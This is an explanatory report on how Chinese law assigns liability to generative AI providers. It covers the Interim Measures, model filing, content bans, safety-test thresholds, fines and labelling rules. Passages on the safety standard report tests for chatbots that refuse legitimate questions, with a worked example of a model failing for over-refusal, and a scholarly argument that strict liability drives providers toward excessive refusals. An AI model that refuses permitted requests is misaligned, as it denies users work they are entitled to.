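# How Chinese law and legal scholarship assign responsibility to generative AI providers

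## Which kinds of Chinese law decide who answers for generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in answer to a user's request. China has no single statute on it. Since 2022, government ministries have issued rules for particular kinds of online service. General statutes cover the questions those rules leave open, such as who pays compensation and who goes to prison. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Artificial Intelligence in China*, calls this a sector-driven approach. One bad output can therefore bring a company before a regulator, a civil judge and a criminal court, each applying different rules.

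### The ranking of legal sources

National statutes rank below only the constitution. China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), passes them, or its Standing Committee does between annual sessions. The Legislation Law reserves some matters for statutes, including creating crimes, authorising detention and setting the basic institutions of civil law.

Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. They can provide for fines, closure or the loss of a licence, but not detention. The State Council has issued none specifically on generative AI, but its Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, include a clause on the security of training data.

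Most duties specific to AI come from departmental rules, one level further down, which ministries and agencies write. The leading agency for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The central text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), is a departmental rule. Under the Legislation Law, such a rule can impose new duties on companies or citizens only if a statute or a State Council decision gives it a basis. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry acting on its own authority can threaten only a warning, public criticism or a small fine, which the State Council capped in 2021 at 100,000 yuan in most cases.

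This is why the heavier penalties for AI companies come from other laws. Han Kun Law Offices, in the newsletter *汉坤专递* (2026), describe the AI rules as departmental rules and lesser official documents built on three statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. According to DLA Piper, regulators use such wider laws to punish breaches of the AI rules, and can fine a company, suspend its service or licence, block it or blacklist it.

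Companies must follow national technical standards marked "GB", while those marked "GB/T" are only recommendations. The 2025 standard on labeling AI-generated content is mandatory, but the one on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is not. It includes guidance on the filings that a company may have to make with the authorities before it opens its service to outside users, so a company that ignores it breaks no law but probably makes its own filing harder.

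The Supreme People's Court also issues two kinds of text. Its judicial interpretations bind lower courts, and judges cite them as grounds for a decision. It uses the title "Opinions" for guidance, which judges can reason from but do not cite as the legal basis of a ruling. The court's 24-article Opinions on AI disputes of 7 September 2026 (the Supreme Court Opinions) are guidance of this kind. Departmental rules, which ministries issue, have a similar place in civil cases. Under the court's 2009 provisions on citation, a civil judgment must rest on statutes and judicial interpretations, and departmental rules can only support the reasoning. A judge may thus treat a breach of the Interim Measures as a sign of carelessness, but the claimant cannot win on the breach alone.

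### The main instruments, 2022 to 2026

The dates below are those on which each text took effect, unless the line gives another event.

- 1 March 2022: the Recommendation Algorithms Provisions, for online services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate information.
- 10 January 2023: the Deep Synthesis Provisions, for services that generate or alter text, voices, faces and video.
- 15 August 2023: the Interim Measures, the first Chinese rules written specifically for generative AI.
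- 1 September 2025: the Labelling Measures and the mandatory standard that implements them, on marking AI-generated content.
- 1 January 2026: the amended Cybersecurity Law, a statute, with a new general clause on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight.
- Spring 2026: trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and development (Han Kun give March as their start, DLA Piper give 3 April as the date of issue).
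- 3 April 2026: a CAC draft on "digital humans", such as virtual presenters, published for comment.
- 8 May 2026: guidelines from the CAC and two other bodies on AI agents, systems that plan and act with some autonomy.
- 15 July 2026: the Human-like Interaction Measures, for services that simulate a personality and interact emotionally with users.
- 7 September 2026: the Supreme Court Opinions (date of issue).

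The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only statute on this list. Its AI clause commits the government to do more but does not settle who is liable to whom.

### Developers, providers, users and platforms

The Interim Measures, in DLA Piper's translation, define a provider as any organization or individual that offers services using generative AI, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's model. They define a user as anyone who uses such a service to generate content. In this report, "provider" means whoever offers the service to the public, "user" covers the person who enters the prompt and also publishes the result, and "developer" means whoever builds or trains the model.

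The Interim Measures do not define developers separately. According to Han Kun, they do not cover a company that only does research or uses a model internally, as long as it offers nothing to the public in China. The Deep Synthesis Provisions reach further up the supply chain by also covering firms that give technical support to someone else's service.

Suppose company A trains a model and sells access to it through a programming interface, and company B uses it to build a companion app. A is the developer. B is a provider, even though it trained nothing, because the public uses its app. But A also fits the wording of the definition of a provider, because it supplies a generative service through an interface. Two companies can therefore be providers of the same output, and much of the later debate about liability concerns which of them could have prevented the harm.

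The fourth actor is the distributing platform, such as a social network, video site or app store, through which the output or the service spreads. The Labelling Measures impose duties on platforms as well as providers. Han Kun, for instance, advises platforms that list apps to check whether an app generates content and whether its labels are complete. Many companies have more than one of these roles. A video site with its own image generator is a provider when it generates a picture and a platform when it shows that picture to others.

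### Administrative, civil and criminal responsibility

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for a pornographic image of a real actress. The provider's filters let the request through, the chatbot produces the image, and the user posts it.

Under administrative law, the provider answers to the state. The CAC or another authority checks whether the provider did what the rules require, and it can act without a complaint from the actress. It might warn the provider, order it to fix its filters, fine it under one of the broader statutes or suspend the service. The user can face a penalty too, because the Interim Measures prohibit anyone from using such a service to generate obscene content.

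Civil responsibility is owed by one private party to another. The actress can sue the user and the provider under the Civil Code for violating her personality rights, which include rights in her likeness and reputation. If she wins, the court can order the defendants to delete the picture, apologise and pay her. The judge has to decide whether the provider harmed her and under what conditions the law makes it pay. Whether the provider had completed its filings with the regulator is at most background to that decision.

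Criminal responsibility again involves the state, but it can lead to prison. The Criminal Law has offences of producing and spreading obscene material, and the police and prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person or organisation committed one of them. The chatbot cannot be the accused, because under Chinese law only natural persons and organisations can commit crimes (that is, be "criminal subjects"). For some of these offences prosecutors must also prove a profit motive, so the same picture may lead to a charge against someone who sells such images but not against the provider.

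None of the three proceedings rules out the others. Under Article 187 of the Civil Code, a person who has borne administrative or criminal responsibility for an act still owes civil compensation for it, and if their assets cannot cover everything, compensation is paid first. The actress would therefore be compensated before the state collected its fine.

### Fault, presumed fault and no fault

A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract between the parties. The actress has no agreement with the provider, so her claim is in tort. The Civil Code has three standards for such claims, which differ in how they treat carelessness.

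Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the default is fault liability. Someone who through fault infringes another person's civil rights and causes damage is liable for it. The claimant normally has to prove the fault, the harm and the causal link. Fault includes both intention and negligence. Negligence means failing to take the precautions a court expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's position.

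The second paragraph of the same article sets out presumed-fault liability, under which the court presumes the defendant is at fault unless the defendant proves otherwise. The Personal Information Protection Law uses this standard when a company's handling of personal data causes harm, because the company can inspect its own systems and a person whose data leaked cannot.

No-fault liability, in Article 1166, makes the defendant pay whether or not it was careless. The best-known example is liability for defective products. If a kettle explodes because of a defect, the manufacturer is liable even if its factory was well run, although it keeps certain defences.

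Suppose the actress sues, and neither side can establish whether the provider's image filter met a reasonable standard. Under fault liability she loses, because she has to prove fault. If fault were presumed, the provider would lose on the same evidence. Under a no-fault rule, the filter's quality would be irrelevant, and the parties would argue over whether the output caused her harm and whether any exemption applied. Because large models are opaque and the provider holds the useful records, the choice of standard will often decide the case.

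Presumed-fault and no-fault liability apply only where a statute provides for them. The CAC can impose duties on providers through departmental rules, but these rank below statutes and cannot make providers liable without fault. Applying either standard to generative AI therefore requires showing that an existing statute, such as the one on defective products, covers the case, or persuading the legislature to pass a new one.

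Many of the disputes go first to China's three internet courts, in Hangzhou (since 2017), Beijing and Guangzhou (both since 2018). These courts hear certain kinds of internet dispute at first instance, and the parties file papers, submit evidence and attend hearings largely online. The losing party can appeal to a higher court. The internet courts' rulings on AI attract a lot of attention because they are often the first on a question, but they do not bind other courts. China does not have binding precedent in the English or American sense, although the Supreme People's Court publishes guiding cases that lower courts should consult.

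China has no AI statute yet, so judges apply existing laws to new facts. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Zhang, 2026) described a Hangzhou case about a worker who evaluated the accuracy of AI models' answers at a financial technology firm. The firm told him that AI could replace him, and fired him when he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled for the worker under existing employment law, because replacing him to save costs was not the "material change in objective circumstances" that a lawful dismissal required. Experts in Zhang's report still thought the lack of a unified framework was hampering the legal system as AI cases multiplied. That is more plausible for questions that existing statutes address less directly.

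### Where the comprehensive AI law stands

At the NPC's 2025 session, several delegates proposed a dedicated AI law. One idea under discussion was to regulate AI services by risk category. Universities have also drafted model laws, which have no legal force. The government has since become more favorable to a dedicated law, but as of early December 2026 no bill was before the legislature.

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both released their legislative plans for the year on 11 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). In the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But the plan lists 14 draft laws for submission to the Standing Committee and 28 more in preparation, and none is an AI law, according to the translation that China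 IP Law Update published as *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The 28 include an amendment to the Product Quality Law, which could affect AI liability if it changes what counts as a product.

The NPC Standing Committee's own plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, and again none is an AI law. The "healthy development" of AI is in a lower category of preparatory projects, alongside measures against online abuse. The relevant bodies are to research and draft these, and the Standing Committee will review the results as circumstances allow. Both plans leave room for urgent additions, so an AI bill in 2026 is unlikely but possible.

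Officials have kept promising AI legislation. On 27 May, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, said the government would speed up research on comprehensive AI legislation (Huanqiu, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*). At the end of July, Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke of accelerating the legislative process for an "AI Law" (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, another official at the agency, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, on laws covering data, computing power and algorithms, and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's report of these remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), added that China still had no national law specifically on AI. None of these officials has publicly given a date for a draft.

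The Standing Committee's agendas are better evidence of progress than press conferences, and they suggest less progress on AI. The agenda for 25 to 28 August, reported in Legal Daily's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十一次委员长会议* (2026), included bills on medical security, farmland, bankruptcy and road traffic, but nothing on AI. The agenda for 2 to 6 November, reported in Legal Daily's *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行* (2026), had one AI item, the approval of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. That agreement is a treaty between states and does not change a chatbot provider's liability.

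A bill normally goes through three readings at separate sessions of the Standing Committee, which usually meets about every two months. Even if the State Council submitted a draft at the next session, the current mix of rules and general statutes would probably still apply to providers well into 2027.

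## What must a provider do before and after it launches a service?

About half of the 24 articles in the Interim Measures impose a duty on the provider. The CAC issued the measures in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for public security and for industry. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides an unofficial English translation in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

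### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a hospital whose own doctors use a model to draft notes has no duties under them.

Companies that sell only to other companies are a harder case, because the Measures do not define "the public". Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, point out that Chinese criminal and administrative law count companies as members of the public. The test is whether the customers form an open-ended group. On that reading, a firm that sells a contract-drafting tool to any business that signs up serves the public, while a firm that builds one for a single bank probably does not.

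The rules apply wherever the provider is based. If a service run from abroad breaks them, Article 20 requires the CAC to ask other authorities to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

### Training data and the people who label it

Under Article 7, providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect other people's intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless a statute provides another ground. They must also take effective measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 requires providers to write clear tagging rules, train the workers who tag examples or grade answers during development, and spot-check their work.

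Under Article 19, regulators inspecting a service can ask the provider to explain the source and size of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. A company that kept no records will struggle to answer, so Han Kun advises providers to record each data source, its legal basis and its ownership.

These articles fit companies that train models. A company that only calls someone else's model has no training data to account for, and the only part of Article 7 that clearly applies to it is the duty to use a foundation model from a lawful source.

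### Filing a model and registering an app

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from 2018 rules on security assessment, which list forums, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and any other channel through which people can voice opinions or organise. Abiri and Huang thought that a tool usable only for planning trips might escape these requirements, but a general chatbot would not. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of Han Kun called the assessment and the filing the core regulatory requirements for generative AI.

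There is more than one kind of filing for a company launching a service. Guangzhou's city government explains the difference in its guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Algorithm filing dates from the Recommendation Algorithms Provisions of 2022. Within ten working days of starting its service, the company must enter its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report in an online system. Model filing is specific to generative AI, and the guide calls it a filing for going online. The company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it gives the model a number and adds it to a public list.

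The CAC runs model filing as a way of carrying out the Interim Measures, although the Measures, in Article 17, mention only the security assessment and the algorithm filing. The word "filing" (*bei'an*, roughly "placing on record") matters legally because a filing is formally a notification, and under the Administrative Licensing Law a ministry's rule cannot create a licence. But a company has to wait for its filing number before it can open its service to the public, so in practice the filing is hard to distinguish from a licence.

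Registration is the lighter procedure, for an app or feature that directly calls a model another company has already filed. The provincial office handles it and does not need to send it to Beijing. In the earlier example, developer A files its model and companion-app company B registers its app. B must then show the public which model its app runs on. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a CAC announcement of 20 November, requires apps already online to display the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently or on the product's details page.

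Anyone building on a model that nobody has filed in China, such as OpenAI's, cannot use the lighter route. That route is also limited to services that call a filed model "directly". If B downloads an open-weight model, retrains it on its own conversations and runs it on its own servers, it is no longer simply calling a filed service, and would probably have to make a full filing itself.

Both lists have grown quickly. The 2025 totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 totals are the 2025 totals minus the additions MLex reports for 2025. The 2026 totals come from the CAC announcement.

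| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and features registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, the authorities accepted 497 filings and 520 registrations, more of each than in all of 2025. Registrations outnumbered filings for the first time, so most new entrants now build on someone else's model. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one for human-like interaction.

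### Answering for output as its producer

Article 9 is the provision Chinese lawyers argue about most. It makes providers "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content in accordance with law". The term for this, content producer responsibility, comes from the CAC's December 2019 rules on online content, which distinguish producers, who make, copy or publish content, from platforms, which carry what others have made. Producers must not create illegal content and must take measures against content that is merely harmful, while platforms must manage what their users post.

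If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local bank is about to fail, the law holds the company responsible as the producer of the rumour, even though no employee wrote or read it. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the user asked for the story or that it merely stored the text. If the law treated the company as a platform, the regulator would instead ask how it handled the rumour once it appeared.

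Article 9 assigns the provider a role "in accordance with law", so other laws determine the consequences of that role. The Civil Code determines whether a breach also proves fault in a civil suit. Abiri and Huang note that the April 2023 draft had a looser phrase, making the provider responsible as producer of "the content generated by the product". The final version uses the established term from the 2019 rules, which they think leaves officials less room to invent new duties.

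Article 9 of the Measures can apply to both the company that supplies a model and the company that builds a service on it. Abiri and Huang conclude that a company supplying a model through a programming interface is accountable for plagiarism, false data or defamation in the model's output. So if company B's companion app runs on company A's model and invents a scandal about a real person, A may be responsible as a producer alongside B. The Measures do not divide responsibility between them. A and B can agree by contract who reimburses whom, but this does not stop the CAC from pursuing either.

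Article 9 also requires a service agreement with each registered user that sets out both sides' rights and duties. *Full steam ahead* (2023), by the law firm Slaughter and May, reads this as a sign that providers may pass some responsibility for compliance to users. The agreement helps a provider against its own user, for example when it closes the account of someone who makes fake nudes. It does little against the woman in the picture or the regulator, because neither is a party to it. Even against the user, the Civil Code voids standard terms that unreasonably free the company from liability.

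The same article makes the provider responsible as a handler of any personal information involved. Article 11 requires the provider to keep prompts and usage records confidential, collect only the personal information it needs, and respond promptly when people ask to see, correct or delete their data.

### Duties once the service is running

When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to promptly stop generating and transmitting the content and to remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If it finds a user engaged in illegal activity, it must warn the user, limit functions or suspend the account. It must also keep the records and report the activity to the authorities.

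The reporting duty requires providers to give the state information about their users. It also gives a provider an awkward choice when its model fails, because an honest report is evidence of the failure. Article 14 does not promise leniency to providers that report their own failures.

Article 15 requires providers to run an accessible complaints channel and to publish its procedures and reply deadlines, though providers set the deadlines themselves. Article 18 also lets users complain directly to the regulator. Article 10 requires providers to publish whom and what their service is for, and to guard against minors becoming dependent on it. Article 12 requires them to label generated images and video.

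### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published a draft in April 2023, three months before the final version. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it for DigiChina, a Stanford project, as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Provider takes "effective measures" to raise accuracy and reliability |
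| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve them |
| Non-compliant output | Provider filters it and, within three months, retrains or otherwise stops it recurring | Provider stops and removes illegal content promptly, corrects the model and reports; no fixed time for retraining |
| Users' identity | Provider must ask for users' real identity | No such clause |
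| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service to the public | Only services that can sway or mobilise the public |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public gets no service |
| Fine set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Most of the changes to the draft favour companies, though some matter less than they seem to. Abiri and Huang call the removal of the real-name clause a clear win for technology companies and privacy advocates. But the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which were already in force, bar providers from letting unverified users publish information, so many services still ask for a phone number. The final text is stricter in one respect, because it requires providers to report illegal output to the authorities and the draft did not.

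The draft's requirement that providers guarantee truthful output was the hardest to defend. A language model produces likely text, and no developer knows how to make one that never states a falsehood. Every company would have broken the rule daily, leaving officials to choose whom to punish. Retraining within three months would also have been a poor remedy for many faults, because training a model to correct one error can disrupt its other answers, and a filter often works sooner.

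Abiri and Huang summarise a seminar on the draft at which Chinese academics made related objections. Xu Ke, of the University of International Business and Economics, argued that rules for online content were poorly suited to a general technology because its risks vary by use. Su Yu, of the People's Public Security University, counted six overlapping layers of safeguards and thought some were redundant. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer who helped draft the Civil Code, warned that strict liability would hold back innovation. He proposed borrowing from medical law, so that a provider would have less liability, or none, for flaws that were unavoidable given the state of the technology.

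Liu Yanhong, an influential criminal-law professor, urged caution. Liu worried that a model trained on inaccurate data would produce large amounts of false information, that some of it would get past existing monitoring, and that checking it would be difficult or very expensive. If so, preventing the output is cheaper than tracking it down afterwards. The argument supports duties on training data and testing, but it gives no reason to punish a provider that did both well.

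Abiri and Huang think the final text still punishes a provider that took proper care, an approach they call outcome-based liability. The Measures forbid certain results without explaining how to avoid them, and contain no exemption for careful providers. They think the phrase "effective measures" does little to protect providers, because Chinese law usually judges effectiveness by results. They cite the 2021 noise pollution law, under which a factory's measures count as effective if the noise falls. By the same standard, a chatbot company would be in breach whenever prohibited content got through, and its safest course would be to refuse far too many requests.

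Slaughter and May interpret the same words the opposite way, as a move from an outcome-based standard to a process-based one. Abiri and Huang partly concede this later in their note, writing that the accuracy benchmarks became relative and now call only for improvement.

The wording of Article 4 suggests that each reading is right about different duties. On accuracy and discrimination, the provider must take effective measures, and a model can become more reliable and still make errors. The bans on subversive, obscene or otherwise prohibited content and on infringing other people's likeness, reputation or privacy are not limited to taking effective measures. Based on the text, the Harvard criticism therefore holds for a banned political statement but is much weaker for an ordinary factual error.

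The note also argues that Beijing meant to slow generative AI down. If so, the filing figures show little sign of it.

### Penalties and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Under Article 21 of the Measures, regulators first apply the wider statutes and State Council regulations. If none of them covers the breach, the authority can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. The authority can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious, but the Measures set no fine of their own.

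The possible fine therefore depends on which statute applies. Misuse of personal information can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. Fines for banned content and poor security come mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, which the NPC Standing Committee amended on 28 October 2025. The amendment's higher fines, in force since 1 January 2026, matter more to providers than its new AI clause, which binds only the state. The law firm Merits & Tree put that clause at the top of its summary in *人工智能月刊* (2025).

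| Conduct | Neglect of network security duties | Failure to stop or remove banned information |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | Warning, with an optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | Warning or public criticism, with an optional fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Refusal to correct, or a more serious case | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan, with possible closure of the site or app or loss of licence |
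| Serious consequences, such as a mass data leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | No separate level |
| Especially serious consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 2 million to 10 million yuan, with suspension, closure or loss of licence |

Before the amendment, a company that left banned information online could be fined at most 500,000 yuan, and only if it refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. The maximum is now 10 million yuan, and regulators can impose a fine when they first find a violation. They can also fine the managers and staff directly responsible up to 1 million yuan each. A new clause confirms that regulators can reduce or waive penalties on the grounds in the Administrative Penalty Law, such as when a breach was minor, harmed nobody, and was corrected promptly.

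The content fines fit chatbots imperfectly, because the duty behind them concerns information that an operator's users publish, and a model's answer is not a user's post. Regulators do not seem to treat this as an obstacle. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that regulators in the Rongchang district of Chongqing penalised the operator of an AI chat site that lacked the required security and moderation systems and let the chat function produce prohibited material. Regulators can charge an operator with lacking these systems without deciding whether the chatbot's output counts as a user's post.

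### What happens to services that do not file

The Cybersecurity Law sets no fine for failing to file a model. A regulator can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service under Article 21. It can also fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the Recommendation Algorithms Provisions if the company refuses to file its algorithm or the case is serious. A large company could easily afford these fines but would be hurt by losing access to users, which is how most known enforcement works.

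Enforcement began before the Interim Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told the developers that they lacked the permits required in China and referred them to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that in the first half of 2024 the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators for giving mainland users access to ChatGPT. Such operators could not have remedied the breach by registering, because the model they relied on had no Chinese filing.

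Later cases involved other services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025) describes ten model cases that the CAC released in September 2025, including one against a technology firm in Zhejiang. The cases covered the safety assessment that deep synthesis services must carry out. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports penalties against four providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC seems to publish such cases mainly to warn others, so they are a poor guide to how often it imposes penalties.

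In April 2026 the CAC opened a national campaign against abuses of AI, with failure to file or register models among its first targets. By early July it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total also includes products with weak moderation, poisoned training data or missing labels, so the number of unfiled services is unknown. But the total is about six times the 2,200 services and apps on the two official lists at the end of October, and many of the 14,000 were probably small products whose makers had never had contact with the regulator.

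During the same campaign, Huawei added a special check of filing and labelling to its app store, so the store can now reject an unfiled app without any official having to find it. Filing lets a provider enter the market but does not protect it from later orders about what its model produces. On 2 September the CAC reported that it had pressed ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which have all filed, to check their own chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie) and block more content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

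## What content must a provider keep out, and how is this checked?

Article 4 of the Interim Measures lists what generative AI must not produce, and it binds users as well as providers. Most of the list predates generative AI, because the CAC's 2019 rules on online content already banned subversive, obscene and defamatory material. Checking for this content is harder than listing it, because a system can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question.

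### The banned categories

The recommended national standard on generative AI security, GB/T 45654-2025, breaks the list into 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, harmful falsehoods | The state and the public |
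| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health | Social groups |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | Authors and businesses |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Misuse of a likeness, defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | Individuals |
| Unsuitable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers about medicine, counselling or finance | Users of those services |

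In the first group, the bans on subversion, separatism and harm to national security or the "national image" protect the state, while those on terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity protect the public. The ban on false information can protect either, since an invented bank failure hurts savers and an invented scandal about a minister mainly hurts the government. The last item covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.

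Who can enforce a ban depends on whom it protects. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude can sue, but only the regulator and, in the most serious cases, prosecutors can act when a chatbot harms the national image. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard defines "national image", and the ban on harming it has no exception for true statements.

### How the standard tests a model

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. It told providers how to assess the safety of a service before filing it. The committee then developed it into a standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The drafters included state technical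 institutes and some of the companies that the standard covers, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a website, data supplier or open dataset, the provider samples the source, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, it samples the data again and applies the same limit. It must then filter all the data. People then examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

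The provider then tests the model's answers with questions it has prepared in advance.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Mark required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Safe answers, judged by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

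An answer is safe if it contains none of the 31 risks. The main bank of test questions must have at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. It must cover every language and medium the service supports, and the provider must update it at least monthly.

The last test checks for excessive caution. Its questions must cover sensitive but legitimate subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, revolutionary martyrs, gender and health. A model that refused to discuss any of these would fail. The standard sets the 90% mark in its main text and gives the refusal rates and question bank sizes in an appendix of reference methods. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods.

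Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples allowed. Human graders find 930 of 1,000 answers safe, or 93%, and the software finds 912 safe, or 91.2%. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, or 97%. But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions that it should answer, or 7%, and the limit is 5%, or 15 questions. Missing one mark is enough to fail the assessment of the model's output, so the chatbot fails because it refuses too many questions that it should answer.

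The company retrains the model to refuse less often. The new version refuses 12 of the legitimate questions (4%), but only 282 of the questions it should refuse (94%). It needed to refuse 285, so it fails again.

Chance also affects the results with samples this small. A model that refuses exactly 95% of forbidden questions in the long run would pass that test only a little more than half the time. The standard does not limit how often a company may repeat the test.

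### What a pass does and does not guarantee

The 90% mark is less lax than it looks beside a flat ban on obscene or subversive content. It applies to what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so filters outside the model can still block many of the unsafe answers. The test questions also concentrate on the 31 risks, so unsafe answers should be much rarer in ordinary use.

Once the service opens, the provider must screen users' prompts with keyword lists or classification models, which are programs that sort text or images into categories. It must publish a rule that it will suspend users who repeatedly enter banned material, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and needs weekly updates. A model that runs on a phone must have its own module for reviewing output and keeping safety logs.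 The provider must reassess the model after any major update.

The main test averages over very different risks, so it protects the state and the public better than it protects individuals, such as a person shown in a fake photograph. If a provider writes only the minimum of 20 questions for each of the seven risks to personal rights, those 140 questions make up 7% of a 2,000-question bank. A model that failed all of them but answered everything else safely would still score about 93% and pass. The refusal test would probably not catch it either, because its questions need to cover only the first two groups of risks. By contrast, a model that failed every question on "socialist core values" would score at most about 80%.

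A minimum score for each risk would be a better test than an overall average, because models are safer on some risks than on others. Yang Weiping and colleagues tested 19 large language models on more than 170,000 items for their benchmark, M3-SafetyBench, and found that performance differed markedly between kinds of risk.

CSET also finds it unclear whether the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, given how fiercely China's AI companies compete and how quickly they release models. Filing gives regulators some leverage before launch, but a company that updates its model every few weeks does much of the later testing itself.

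### Labels on AI-generated content

Filters cannot stop a harmless-looking output from misleading people later. For example, a picture of a flooded street doesn't break any rule until someone posts it as news. Chinese rules address this risk with labels.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions require the provider to review both prompts and results. A provider that lets people edit faces or voices must tell them to get the consent of the person concerned. The duty to label also comes from these provisions. Article 16 requires a mark that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the output could mislead the public, as with synthetic voices, swapped faces or chatbots that write like a person. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove these marks.

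The provisions did not specify what a label should look like or what a social network should do when one was missing. The 2025 Labelling Measures, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, settle much of this. They distinguish visible labels, which people can see or hear, from hidden ones, which are stored in the file's data.

The generating service must add both a visible and a hidden label. The visible label on a video goes on the opening frame and around the player. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal, and text can carry a notice at the start, at the end or beside it on the screen. If users can download or copy the content, the file must keep its visible label. The hidden label goes in the metadata, the descriptive information stored in a file, and records that the content is AI-generated, the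 provider's name or code, and a serial number. The Measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks.

Users who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The distributing platform must check the file and add a notice according to what it finds:

| What the platform finds | Notice it must add |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
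| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The content may be AI-generated |
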